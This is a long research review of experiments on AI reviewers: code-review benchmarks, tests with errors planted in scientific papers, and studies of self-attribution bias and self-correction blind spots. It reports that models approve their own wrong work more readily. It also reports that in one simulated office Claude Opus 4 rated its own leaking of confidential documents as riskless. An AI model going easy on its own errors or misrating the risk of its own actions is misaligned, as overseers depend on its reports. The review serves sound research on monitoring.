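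Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, has the reviewer identify a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, check the image for that feature, and then base its verdict on what it found. The separation rose to 0.57 standard deviations, which is still small, and the reviewer rejected 38% of correct answers. On MedXpertQA, where plain review had its lowest balanced accuracy, MirageCheck did not improve it.

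When the models revised their answers over five rounds of plain review, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck reviews, it was almost unchanged at 41.3%.

An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that the odds of a reviewer error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Leniency alone can produce a ratio this high, so the figure is not strong evidence that the reviewer shares the author's faulty reasoning. Suppose a reviewer approves 88% of answers at random, regardless of whether they are right or how the author reached them. It errs on 88% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones, so its odds of error are 7.3 for wrong answers and 0.14 for right ones, a ratio of 54.

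Comparing how models review wrong answers from different sources gives better evidence of shared mistakes. In controlled tests, the models accepted their own errors more readily than errors from other sources, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The reviews took place in fresh conversations, so a tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns cannot explain this.

The earlier version also compared types of question. Reviewers did best on measurements, but still often approved between 50% and 70% of wrong answers. On differential diagnosis, which requires choosing among diseases that could explain the same findings, several approved more than 95%. Author models and reviewers both did worst on the questions that needed the most clinical knowledge. This would fit reviewers missing errors because they lack knowledge, although any reviewer might find the same questions hard.

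### Ten current models reviewing code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested much stronger models and let them run the code. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, comes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a chain of 20 requests, and each request builds on the code as the agent left it. The agent starts every request in a fresh conversation and never learns whether its earlier work was right. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers determine whether each request succeeded.

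For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten author models. They paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written in another attempt at the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, including its own. The researchers removed identifying details from the version history so that reviewers could not look up the author. Reviewers could write and run tests, and could approve, reject or abstain. Each review could use up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of computing time.

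| Reviewer | Wrong work approved | Correct work rejected | J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
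| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI, the GLM models from Zhipu and Kimi from Moonshot. The last column is the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong implementation and approved the correct one. Reviews that ended without a verdict lower J, which is why GLM-5.3-Flash's J is slightly negative.

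Seven reviewers approved between 77% and 95% of the wrong code and rejected little of the correct code. The three OpenAI models rejected far more of both. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished wrong code from correct code.

If every review ends in a verdict, J equals the share of pairs that a reviewer told apart correctly minus the share that it got the wrong way round. GPT-6 Astra got 8.6% of pairs right, so its J implies that it reversed between 7% and 8%. It gave both implementations the same verdict in the other 84% or so. Independent random verdicts with the same rejection rates would have differed much more often. Its verdicts therefore seem to have depended mainly on things that both implementations shared, such as the request or the author's style, rather than on the fault.

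### Why running tests did not help

In 94–98% of reviews, the reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, but restricting the analysis to those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of test suites that failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one, at only 12.8%.

A test written by a model checks code against that model's interpretation of the request. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone, the developers' correct code passed them in only 30–56% of cases. The models had misinterpreted the request or added requirements the developers did not have. A reviewer that relies on such tests will reject correct code, which may partly explain the strict reviewers' false rejections.

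The tests that author agents ran on their own work had the same weakness. Agents ran tests before submitting for 97% of requests, but submissions that followed a passing test run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions.

Some faults also affect behaviour that the request doesn't mention. In one chain, the eighth request asked for three new decorators (markers that change what a Python function does), two of which had to register a command even when used alone. The ninth asked that all three work together on one function. GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were one commit old and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them so that they no longer worked alone, ran 41 tests, which passed, and submitted the code. The ninth request did not mention using the decorators alone, so a reviewer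 who read only that request would have little reason to check it. In about 29% of all failures in the main experiment, the new code broke something that had worked before.

### How reviewers treated their own code

The three strict reviewers were much less strict with their own code. Each approved 68–82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of the other authors'. Each also rejected only 14–34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45–61% of the others'. They approved their own code more often whether it was right or wrong, so the difference was mainly in their threshold for approval.

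Nothing in the conversation marked the work as theirs. The difference could come from a preference for familiar text, or from author and reviewer interpreting the request the same way. A model that reads an ambiguous sentence one way will approve code that follows that reading, even when the hidden tests require another. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Among the lenient reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 showed the largest gap, approving 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors' wrong code. Part of this gap may exist because Opus 5.5 is the strongest author and its remaining errors are harder to find. The gap was only 4–5 points for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the data for the other four lenient reviewers are consistent with no gap. Reviewers that approve more than 90% of wrong work have little room to favour their own.

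These differences also undermine the correction Jain and colleagues proposed, which assigns each reviewer a single false approval rate regardless of author. GPT-6 Astra's rate depends heavily on whether it wrote the code.

### How hard and how reliable the test is

Every wrong implementation in the review experiment came from an agent that had finished its work, usually tested it, and reported it complete. Because the author had already had a chance to catch these errors, they are harder to catch than a random selection of faults. In the earlier example of a model with a 40% blind spot, one review caught 42% of the errors. If the author has already removed those, 69% of the remaining errors lie in the blind spot, and another review by the same model will catch only 22% of them.

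The pairing narrows the sample further, to requests that the same author sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

The hidden tests are also imperfect. Language models examined all 4,787 failures in the main experiment and judged that 795 of them (17%) involved a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person checked these judgments. If the review sample contained the same share of disputed failures and Claude Opus 5.5 had approved all of them, it would still have approved 72% of the implementations that were really wrong, so faulty labels of this kind cannot explain the lenient reviewers' results.

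Incomplete tests may account for some of the false rejections. An implementation can pass the tests and still have a fault they don't cover, so a strict reviewer could be right to reject it. But if such faults caused most of the rejections, we would expect the reviewer to reject the known wrong implementations clearly more often than those that pass the tests.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much a reliable check would help. When the agent's code failed the hidden tests for a request, they told the agent that external verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average chain completion, meaning that the final code passed every test, rose from 51% to 59%.

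The gain varied widely between models. GLM-5.3 went from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained only one point, well within the margin of error. Repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which working behaviour broke at some point.

Agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request without the message, and 28% to 60% with it. They could therefore find and fix many faults they had not noticed unprompted, so missing knowledge cannot be the only reason reviewers approve wrong work. Starting a new conversation about the same code without the message did not help.

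More specific information helped more. When the researchers named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failures in one round, compared with 17% after the bare message. When they repeated the bare message for up to four rounds, it repaired only 29%.

False alarms reduced the benefit of supervision. In a separate experiment with 100 chains, each run as a single conversation, GPT-5.6 completed 44% without a supervisor and 60% with a perfect one. Completion fell to 58% when the supervisor also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and to 47% when it rejected half of them. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern.

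The supervisor in these experiments still caught every failure, and none of the ten AI reviewers could replace it. The strict reviewers reject about half of all correct work, as the worst supervisor did, and miss at least 40% of the failures. The lenient ones would raise few false alarms but miss at least three quarters of the failures.

### From test rates to expected rates

A known-answer test measures how a reviewer handles a particular collection of work. Claude Opus 5.5 had a J of 0.47 at medium effort in the test on Django patches described earlier, but only 0.15 on BOBA-Bench. The two tests differ in their projects, instructions and effort settings, and in how the researchers selected the faults. Neither figure measures the model's general ability to review code, and it would be a mistake to rank two reviewers by results from different tests.

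Half of the implementations in the review experiment were also wrong by design, whereas the agents in the main experiment failed only 8.6% of requests. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed work with that failure rate and kept its measured error rates, 7.3% of the code it approved would be wrong. For GPT-6 Astra the figure would be 8.4%, and it would reject more than half of the correct code.

Results were more informative when experiments changed one condition at a time, because error rates alone do not show why reviewers make errors. The experiments hid the first answer, named the failing test, or compared how reviewers judged their own work and the work of others.

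### Lenient and strict reviewers

Approval by default is common, but the three strict reviewers are evidence that it is not universal among language models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 rejected most of the correct code, even though they had the same implementations and tools as the other seven reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a milder exception among older models.

The origin of that threshold is less clear. All three strict reviewers on BOBA-Bench come from OpenAI, so their shared strictness may reflect one developer's training choices. They also ran at a higher reasoning setting than the Claude models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Cuadron and Gupta did not vary that setting in the review experiment. The OpenAI models' leniency towards their own code shows that the threshold can shift even within one model.

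All the reviewers on BOBA-Bench, whether lenient or strict, were poor at telling correct work from incorrect work, and none had a J above 0.15. Stricter instructions alone are therefore unlikely to fix the lenient ones.

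## Tests with errors planted in scientific papers

No hidden test can settle whether a scientific paper is right. A paper may have several faults, some more serious than others, and experts often disagree about whether to publish it. Researchers therefore test reviewers by planting errors. They change a number, an equation or a sentence in a real paper so that it is wrong, then check whether the reviewer identifies the change. The detection rates below are the share of planted errors that reviewers identified, not the share of papers they rejected.

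### How researchers plant an error

Most recent tests use language models to write the errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a script picked out equations, proofs and claims in papers from eight fields. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote some of them and explained why each new version was wrong. A second script discarded edits that broke the document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 discarded those that looked like typos or did not create an error. To score a review, the researchers looked for comments that quoted the altered text, and a model judged whether each comment described the planted error.

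The reviewer must also have some way to notice the planted error. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) says earlier tests rarely established this. Alharbi's own edits leave contrary evidence in the paper. For example, one edited abstract claims a 2.5× speed-up, while the results section still reports 2.25×.

A fixed list of error types can miss what matters in a particular paper. *FLAWS* (2025) therefore starts from the paper's main claims and has a model alter the text so that one of those claims no longer holds. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) adds that planted errors suit tests of reviewers with internet access, because an online search will not find an error that exists only in the altered copy. These reviewers could still find the original paper and compare it with the altered copy.

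### Human reviewers and the meaning of a miss

Medical journals tested human reviewers this way long before language models existed. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and none of their reviewers found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. In the same year, Baxt and colleagues reported that 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a manuscript. A later experiment used reviewers from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and three articles with nine major errors each. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the errors (29–33%), according to *Keep calm and carry on*. AI reviewers have been tested on different papers and errors, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

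Reviewers who miss errors in a paper may still reject it. In a randomised trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejection. One error can be enough for a reviewer to reject a paper, and a reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each of nine errors will notice at least one 96% of the time. If the paper contains a single error, the same reviewer will miss it 70% of the time. Estimating a false approval rate from a detection rate therefore requires knowing how many errors the papers contain and how much weight the reviewer gives them.

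A reviewer can also mention an error but barely change its verdict. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models score 60 recent papers from 0 to 100. Changing five numbers in a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it lowered its score by less than 3.5 points on average. For two of the models, this drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

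More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, which the researchers take as evidence that the models detected the errors. But the count includes quotations in the review's summary, so it would also include a review that repeated a wrong result as fact. The share of reviews that recognised an error may therefore be much lower. In a pilot experiment where the judge was given the clean and altered versions together, it preferred the clean one in 88–94% of pairs.

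### Twelve reviewers on the same papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI reviewers. It used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, each set posted on a single day after the models' training data ended. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. An altered copy normally contained four planted errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. There were 177 errors in the astrophysics papers and 180 in the machine-learning papers.

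Twelve systems reviewed the papers, although one covered only astrophysics. Three general models each worked under two sets of instructions, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 5,946-word guide. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, used the same two sets but could also run code and fetch papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses models from three developers and has a separate module for each type of error.

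| Reviewer | Instructions | Detection, astrophysics | Detection, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | long guide | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | long guide | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | long guide | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | long guide | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
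| Claude Code | one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | built in | 40.7% | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | built in | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | built in | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The margins of error are 5 to 9 points for all but the last two systems, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear. On astrophysics, Skepthical scores almost 70 points higher than the two weakest systems. Under the one-sentence prompt, the choice of model alone changes the result by about 50 points.

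The two weakest systems are small open models fine-tuned on machine-learning papers or reviews, but they did almost as badly in that field as in astrophysics. Their small size alone does not explain this, since *ProReviewer* (2026), a trained reviewer with 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors in a different test.

A panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, used a record of every planted error to decide whether a review had named one. The models did not credit reviews from their own family more often. One of the researchers checked 132 decisions on a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

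Detection also depended on the error's type and severity. The next table shows averages across all but the two weakest systems. Each cell gives the astrophysics figure first, then the machine learning figure.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 22% | 13% / 31% | 24% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 57% | 59% / 70% | 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 55% | 40% / 59% | 59% / 64% |
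| General | 54% / 71% | 41% / 45% | 69% / 81% |

Reviewers missed most of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, even the blatant ones. One blatant error changed a well-known upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower limit. Among the general errors, reviewers found the "subtle" ones more often than the "clear" ones, because many of the subtle ones were typos and the clear ones included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results. A total detection rate counts typos and mismatches equally, although only a mismatch could undermine a paper's findings.

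### What an instruction to verify changes

Alharbi tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, on 55 machine-learning submissions with 145 planted errors. When prompted for an ordinary review, the models named 12.1% of the errors. They named 22.2% when prompted instead to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the images.

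The gain implies that the models could find some errors they had missed, much as the word "Wait" prompted models to correct their own mistakes. However, 78% of the errors still went unmentioned. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model ever caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Supplying the figures lowered detection from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway. Both models also gave high scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected.

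Alharbi used the verification prompt only on altered papers, so the experiment cannot show whether false complaints rose as well. Zubeldia and colleagues did measure this, as the share of complaints about clean copies that a separate set of checks found clearly false. (This differs from a false rejection rate, which counts papers.) They also tried a third prompt, of 471 words, that did little more than name the four types of error and give examples. Claude Opus 4.7 produced these results on astrophysics:

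| Instructions | Errors detected | Complaints judged false |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| 471 words | 52.5% | 19.3% |
| 5,946 words | 53.3% | 5.2% |

The short list produced nearly all of the gain in detection but also led Claude to make false complaints far more often. The long guide kept the gain with fewer false complaints. On machine-learning papers, however, the share of complaints that were false was almost the same under both prompts, at 10.9% and 11.5%. The judges also agreed far less about false complaints than about detections, because they had no answer key for the clean papers.

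### Small mathematical changes and missing text

Nguyen and colleagues compared review systems as well as models. A single prompt to GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors planted in 24 papers. OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary, found 71.6% with the same model. Its advantage came mainly from errors that a reader can detect only by following the text across a paragraph or more.

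| Type of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local changes to mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% |

AI reviewers missed flipped signs and changed indices more often than flawed experiments. Some of these may not be real misses, because when the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand, they judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. These were concentrated among changed numbers and empirical claims. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.5 found at least 73% of the mathematical errors under every prompt, so the detection rate for a broad type of error depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

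Errors made by deleting text are even harder to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so obvious that the models found nearly all of it, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by removing sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration (a public plan made before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the authors selected favourable results. The remaining text contains no contradiction, so a reviewer has to know what a psychology paper should disclose to notice the gap.

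Systems that wrote more comments tended to catch more errors. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Reviewer3 made 125. Reviewer3 also did poorly in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, at 26.5%. Those researchers suggest it is meant to report a few important problems. If so, it might detect some errors but leave them out. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong, so the test doesn't establish whether the longer reviews were better.

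### How real errors may differ

Litvak sampled errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers, so the errors that AI reviewers miss could be rare or the most common. Errors written by a language model may also be easy for language models to detect, a bias that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.

A planted error also usually contradicts something elsewhere in the paper. Authors who misread their own data, however, tend to repeat the mistake in the abstract, tables and conclusion, so checking for contradictions won't reveal it. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch this kind of mistake.

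The errors that AI agents make when writing papers also tend to be small. Nguyen and Bagci had two models audit a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, and the models agreed that about 4% were wrong. Typical errors were rounding mistakes, wrong units and percentages calculated from the wrong total. One paper reported a change of 48 percentage points instead of 24 because the agent had written a count of 48 episodes out of 200 as a percentage.

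### Evidence from outside the text

A reviewer can compare an abstract with a table using the paper alone, but it needs material from outside the paper to check whether a cited paper supports a claim or whether a number follows from the data. Skepthical downloads the cited papers and has a model compare them with the text. It found 46.7% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, reviewers that relied on their models' training did about as well as Skepthical, probably because that training covered machine learning literature better than astrophysics.

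Claude Code could have fetched the same astrophysics papers but never did, even with the long guide, according to the records of its work. With that guide, it wrote and ran scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the model without tools.

Nguyen and Bagci tested this point directly for numbers. With PaperAnchor, an agent that writes a number into a paper must also write a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data. A program runs the recipe and accepts the number only if

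|r − v| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ

where r is the recipe's result, v is the printed number and d is its count of decimal places. If the recipe gives 81.8421, the paper may print 81.8 but not 84.8. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing session, and it may not contain the printed value. No language model takes part in the check.

The researchers planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers, up to six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft after receiving a review from another run of Sonnet, and only the form of checking varied.

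| Checking during revision | Errors left per paper | Errors corrected, of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 61 |
| Check offered as a tool in the prompt | 2.96 | 67 |
| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 73 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 after the revision | 0.12 | 135 |
| Automatic check, with a message after each edit | 0 | 137 |
| Automatic check that blocks faulty edits | 0 | 138 |

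The random refusals test whether an interruption alone makes the agent recheck and fix its numbers. They removed few additional errors, so the working check helped because of the information it gave. Its message was detailed, naming each failing number and giving the value that the recipe produced. The bare failure messages in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment led to far fewer repairs.

All 24 drafts had an AI review in every condition. With no other check, a review of the text alone left more than half of the planted errors in place. The Opus audit removed nearly all of them, at least partly because it could recalculate numbers from the data. Opus is also a stronger model than Sonnet, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model. After the audit, the writer changed 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes, 13 of them in one paper where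 the audit and the recipes counted different sets of models.

With the automatic check, Sonnet corrected every flattering error that the check reported, even when a note from the "lead author" instructed it not to weaken the paper's headline findings. Results with the optional tool varied more between writers. Sonnet left about half of the errors, Haiku 5.5 about one in seven and Opus 5.5 none, but Haiku and Opus also worked through five to six times as many steps. The researchers did not run those two without the tool, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

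Every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, which is the easiest case for this method. The sample of numbers that agents had written themselves was a harder test. People recalculated 122 of those numbers from the raw data and found 16 errors. The automatic check had flagged 14 of the errors, along with 27 correct numbers. An Opus audit had flagged 12 of the errors, along with 10 correct numbers, and together the two methods caught all 16. In both errors that the automatic check missed, the recipe correctly calculated the wrong quantity. One recipe counted 14 data series where the paper should have reported 12, because two were variants of series already counted.

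## Experiments that move the review out of the author's conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, with labels that distinguish the user's messages from the model's own replies. Researchers can therefore put the same patch or essay under either label without changing a word. If the reviewer's rating changes, the work's content and style cannot be the reason. A variant keeps the text in the same place and changes only a sentence naming its author.

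Both designs test the consistency explanation, which predicts that a model will judge work more leniently when it appears in the model's own earlier turns.

### The same work in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models rated code patches, actions taken with email and other software, and short texts. Each piece of work appeared in up to three positions: in the same response as the rating (same turn), in the model's previous reply (previous turn) and in a user's message in a new conversation (fresh context).

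In one experiment, the models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real open-source projects, and scored each patch for correctness. The projects' own tests determined which patches were correct. Because the scores were on a scale, the researchers could measure how well a reviewer told correct patches from wrong ones separately from how lenient it was. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1. Adding the same amount to every score makes a reviewer more lenient but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

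The table shows the results for GPT-5 on its own patches. The last column applies the earlier bell-curve model, with the cutoff set so that the reviewer rejects 5% of correct patches.

| Position of the patch | AUROC | Wrong patches detected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 95% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 54% |

GPT-5 raised its scores for wrong patches more than for correct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups' scores. A stricter cutoff could not fully fix this, because it would also reject more correct patches.

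The 0.99 is much better than any result on BOBA-Bench, but the wrong patches may have been unusually easy to recognise. The authors wrote them in one attempt without running tests, while the agents on BOBA-Bench had usually tested their code before submitting. The drop between positions is therefore more informative than the starting value.

In another test, the models decided whether to approve patches that contained a known security flaw. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve a patch when it appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation. Because all the patches were unsafe, this result alone doesn't show whether the models became more lenient toward all patches or worse at telling safe patches from unsafe ones. A fivefold increase could also mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

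In a simulated office where Claude Opus 4 could forward confidential documents to outsiders, it sometimes rated doing so 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the action was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

### Why tests on stored examples understate the bias

Self-attribution bias depends on who actually produced the work as well as on where the work appears in the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though it had written them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. This comparison changes both the reviewer and the authorship, but Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches, and the inflated scores were concentrated where a model rated its own.

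They conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. A general preference for familiar text cannot explain the difference between positions, because the text was just as familiar in a fresh context.

This is a problem for developers, who often test reviewers on stored examples from other models or from people. Pasting those examples into the reviewer's own turn usually does not reproduce the bias. With one set of stored essays, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essay as their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that self-review was too strict, and then deploy a reviewer that was lenient towards its own work.

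The effect can also appear with stored examples. Ratings shifted on 200 prepared scenarios involving scam emails, pop-ups and system notifications, none of which came from the model under test.

### Stating who wrote the work

Telling a model that it wrote something affects its rating much less than placing the text in the model's own turn. When Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user's message and varied only the stated author, each model's average rating typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale.

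*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labels saying who made a selection consistently affected the scores given by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models scored sets of 20 story ideas that models had chosen from a common list of 200. The judges saw only ready-made sentences, so the writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to sets labelled as another model's.

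The two results are similar in size relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of possible scores, and half a point in the other experiment is 5%. For research proposals, the label added only 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings. Neither task has a known answer, so the experiment does not show whether labels make reviewers miss errors.

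A particular model's name can also affect ratings. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rate blog posts under true and false author labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the post. Leaving the author's name out of a review request avoids this influence and has no downside.

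### The self-correction blind spot

A model has a self-correction blind spot if it corrects an error in a user's message but not the same error in its own reply. One example in *Self-Correction Bench* gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected this answer and explained the sum when it appeared in the user's message. But when the experimenter wrote it into the model's reply and let the model continue, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

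The benchmark defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct final answer. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached it 99.7% of the time when the user's message contained the error and 42.7% of the time when its own reply did. Its blind spot was therefore 57%. Across trivial questions, school mathematics and harder problems it averaged 41%, compared with the 64.5% average for the fourteen open models.

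Those errors were planted, and the effect was much smaller for the models' own errors. When the researcher moved these into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. A model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weakest, so it would miss many of them wherever they appeared. The percentages are a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch.

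Training on corrections appears to reduce the blind spot. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot fell by 76% after fine-tuning on 5,306 worked examples that included corrections. The researcher also shifted the internal activity of two small models towards the pattern that user text produces. The models then corrected more errors in their own replies with the same prompt.

### Moving a single wrong claim

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with a similar method. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks in which the model failed to correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, the prompt also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a block labelled as memory.

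Models named and rejected the claim more often when it was repeated in an outside role. In the best condition for each setting, the rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53% to 93% on arithmetic, and Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 93% on logic puzzles.

The repetition might have helped only by pointing to the faulty step. To test this, the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which added only 7 points. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-72B, the correction rate was 17% with no repetition, 33–40% when brackets or similar marks set off the repeated claim, and 70% when the claim appeared as a memory. Giving the same model a general warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

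The final answers hardly changed, however, so the large gains do not mean that the underlying work improved by as much. Models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. In a review, that omission matters because the reader will not learn about the error. Each setting had only 30 tasks, chosen because the model had already failed on them, and the models date mostly from 2024 and 2025.

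In both experiments, errors planted in the model's own turn had a strong effect, which seems to conflict with the weak effect that Khullar and colleagues found for work by other authors. The difference may lie in the task. Their reviewers had to score a specific piece of finished work, whereas a model continuing its own reasoning can pass over a wrong step without judging it.

### Commitment to a visible answer

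Hiding a model's earlier answer is a simpler test of commitment. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model could then change its answer, sometimes after receiving advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer. Without advice, it never changed an answer that it could see.

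The model did more than copy the answer it saw. In a second task, it had to pick the even number from a pair, which it could do perfectly. When the experimenters replaced its first answer with the wrong number, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, but some of the advice it received supported those answers.

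### Longer reasoning

If the bias came from hasty judgement, more time to reason should reduce it. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its own code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that in those cases the long reasoning may have made the work look less like something the model had just produced.

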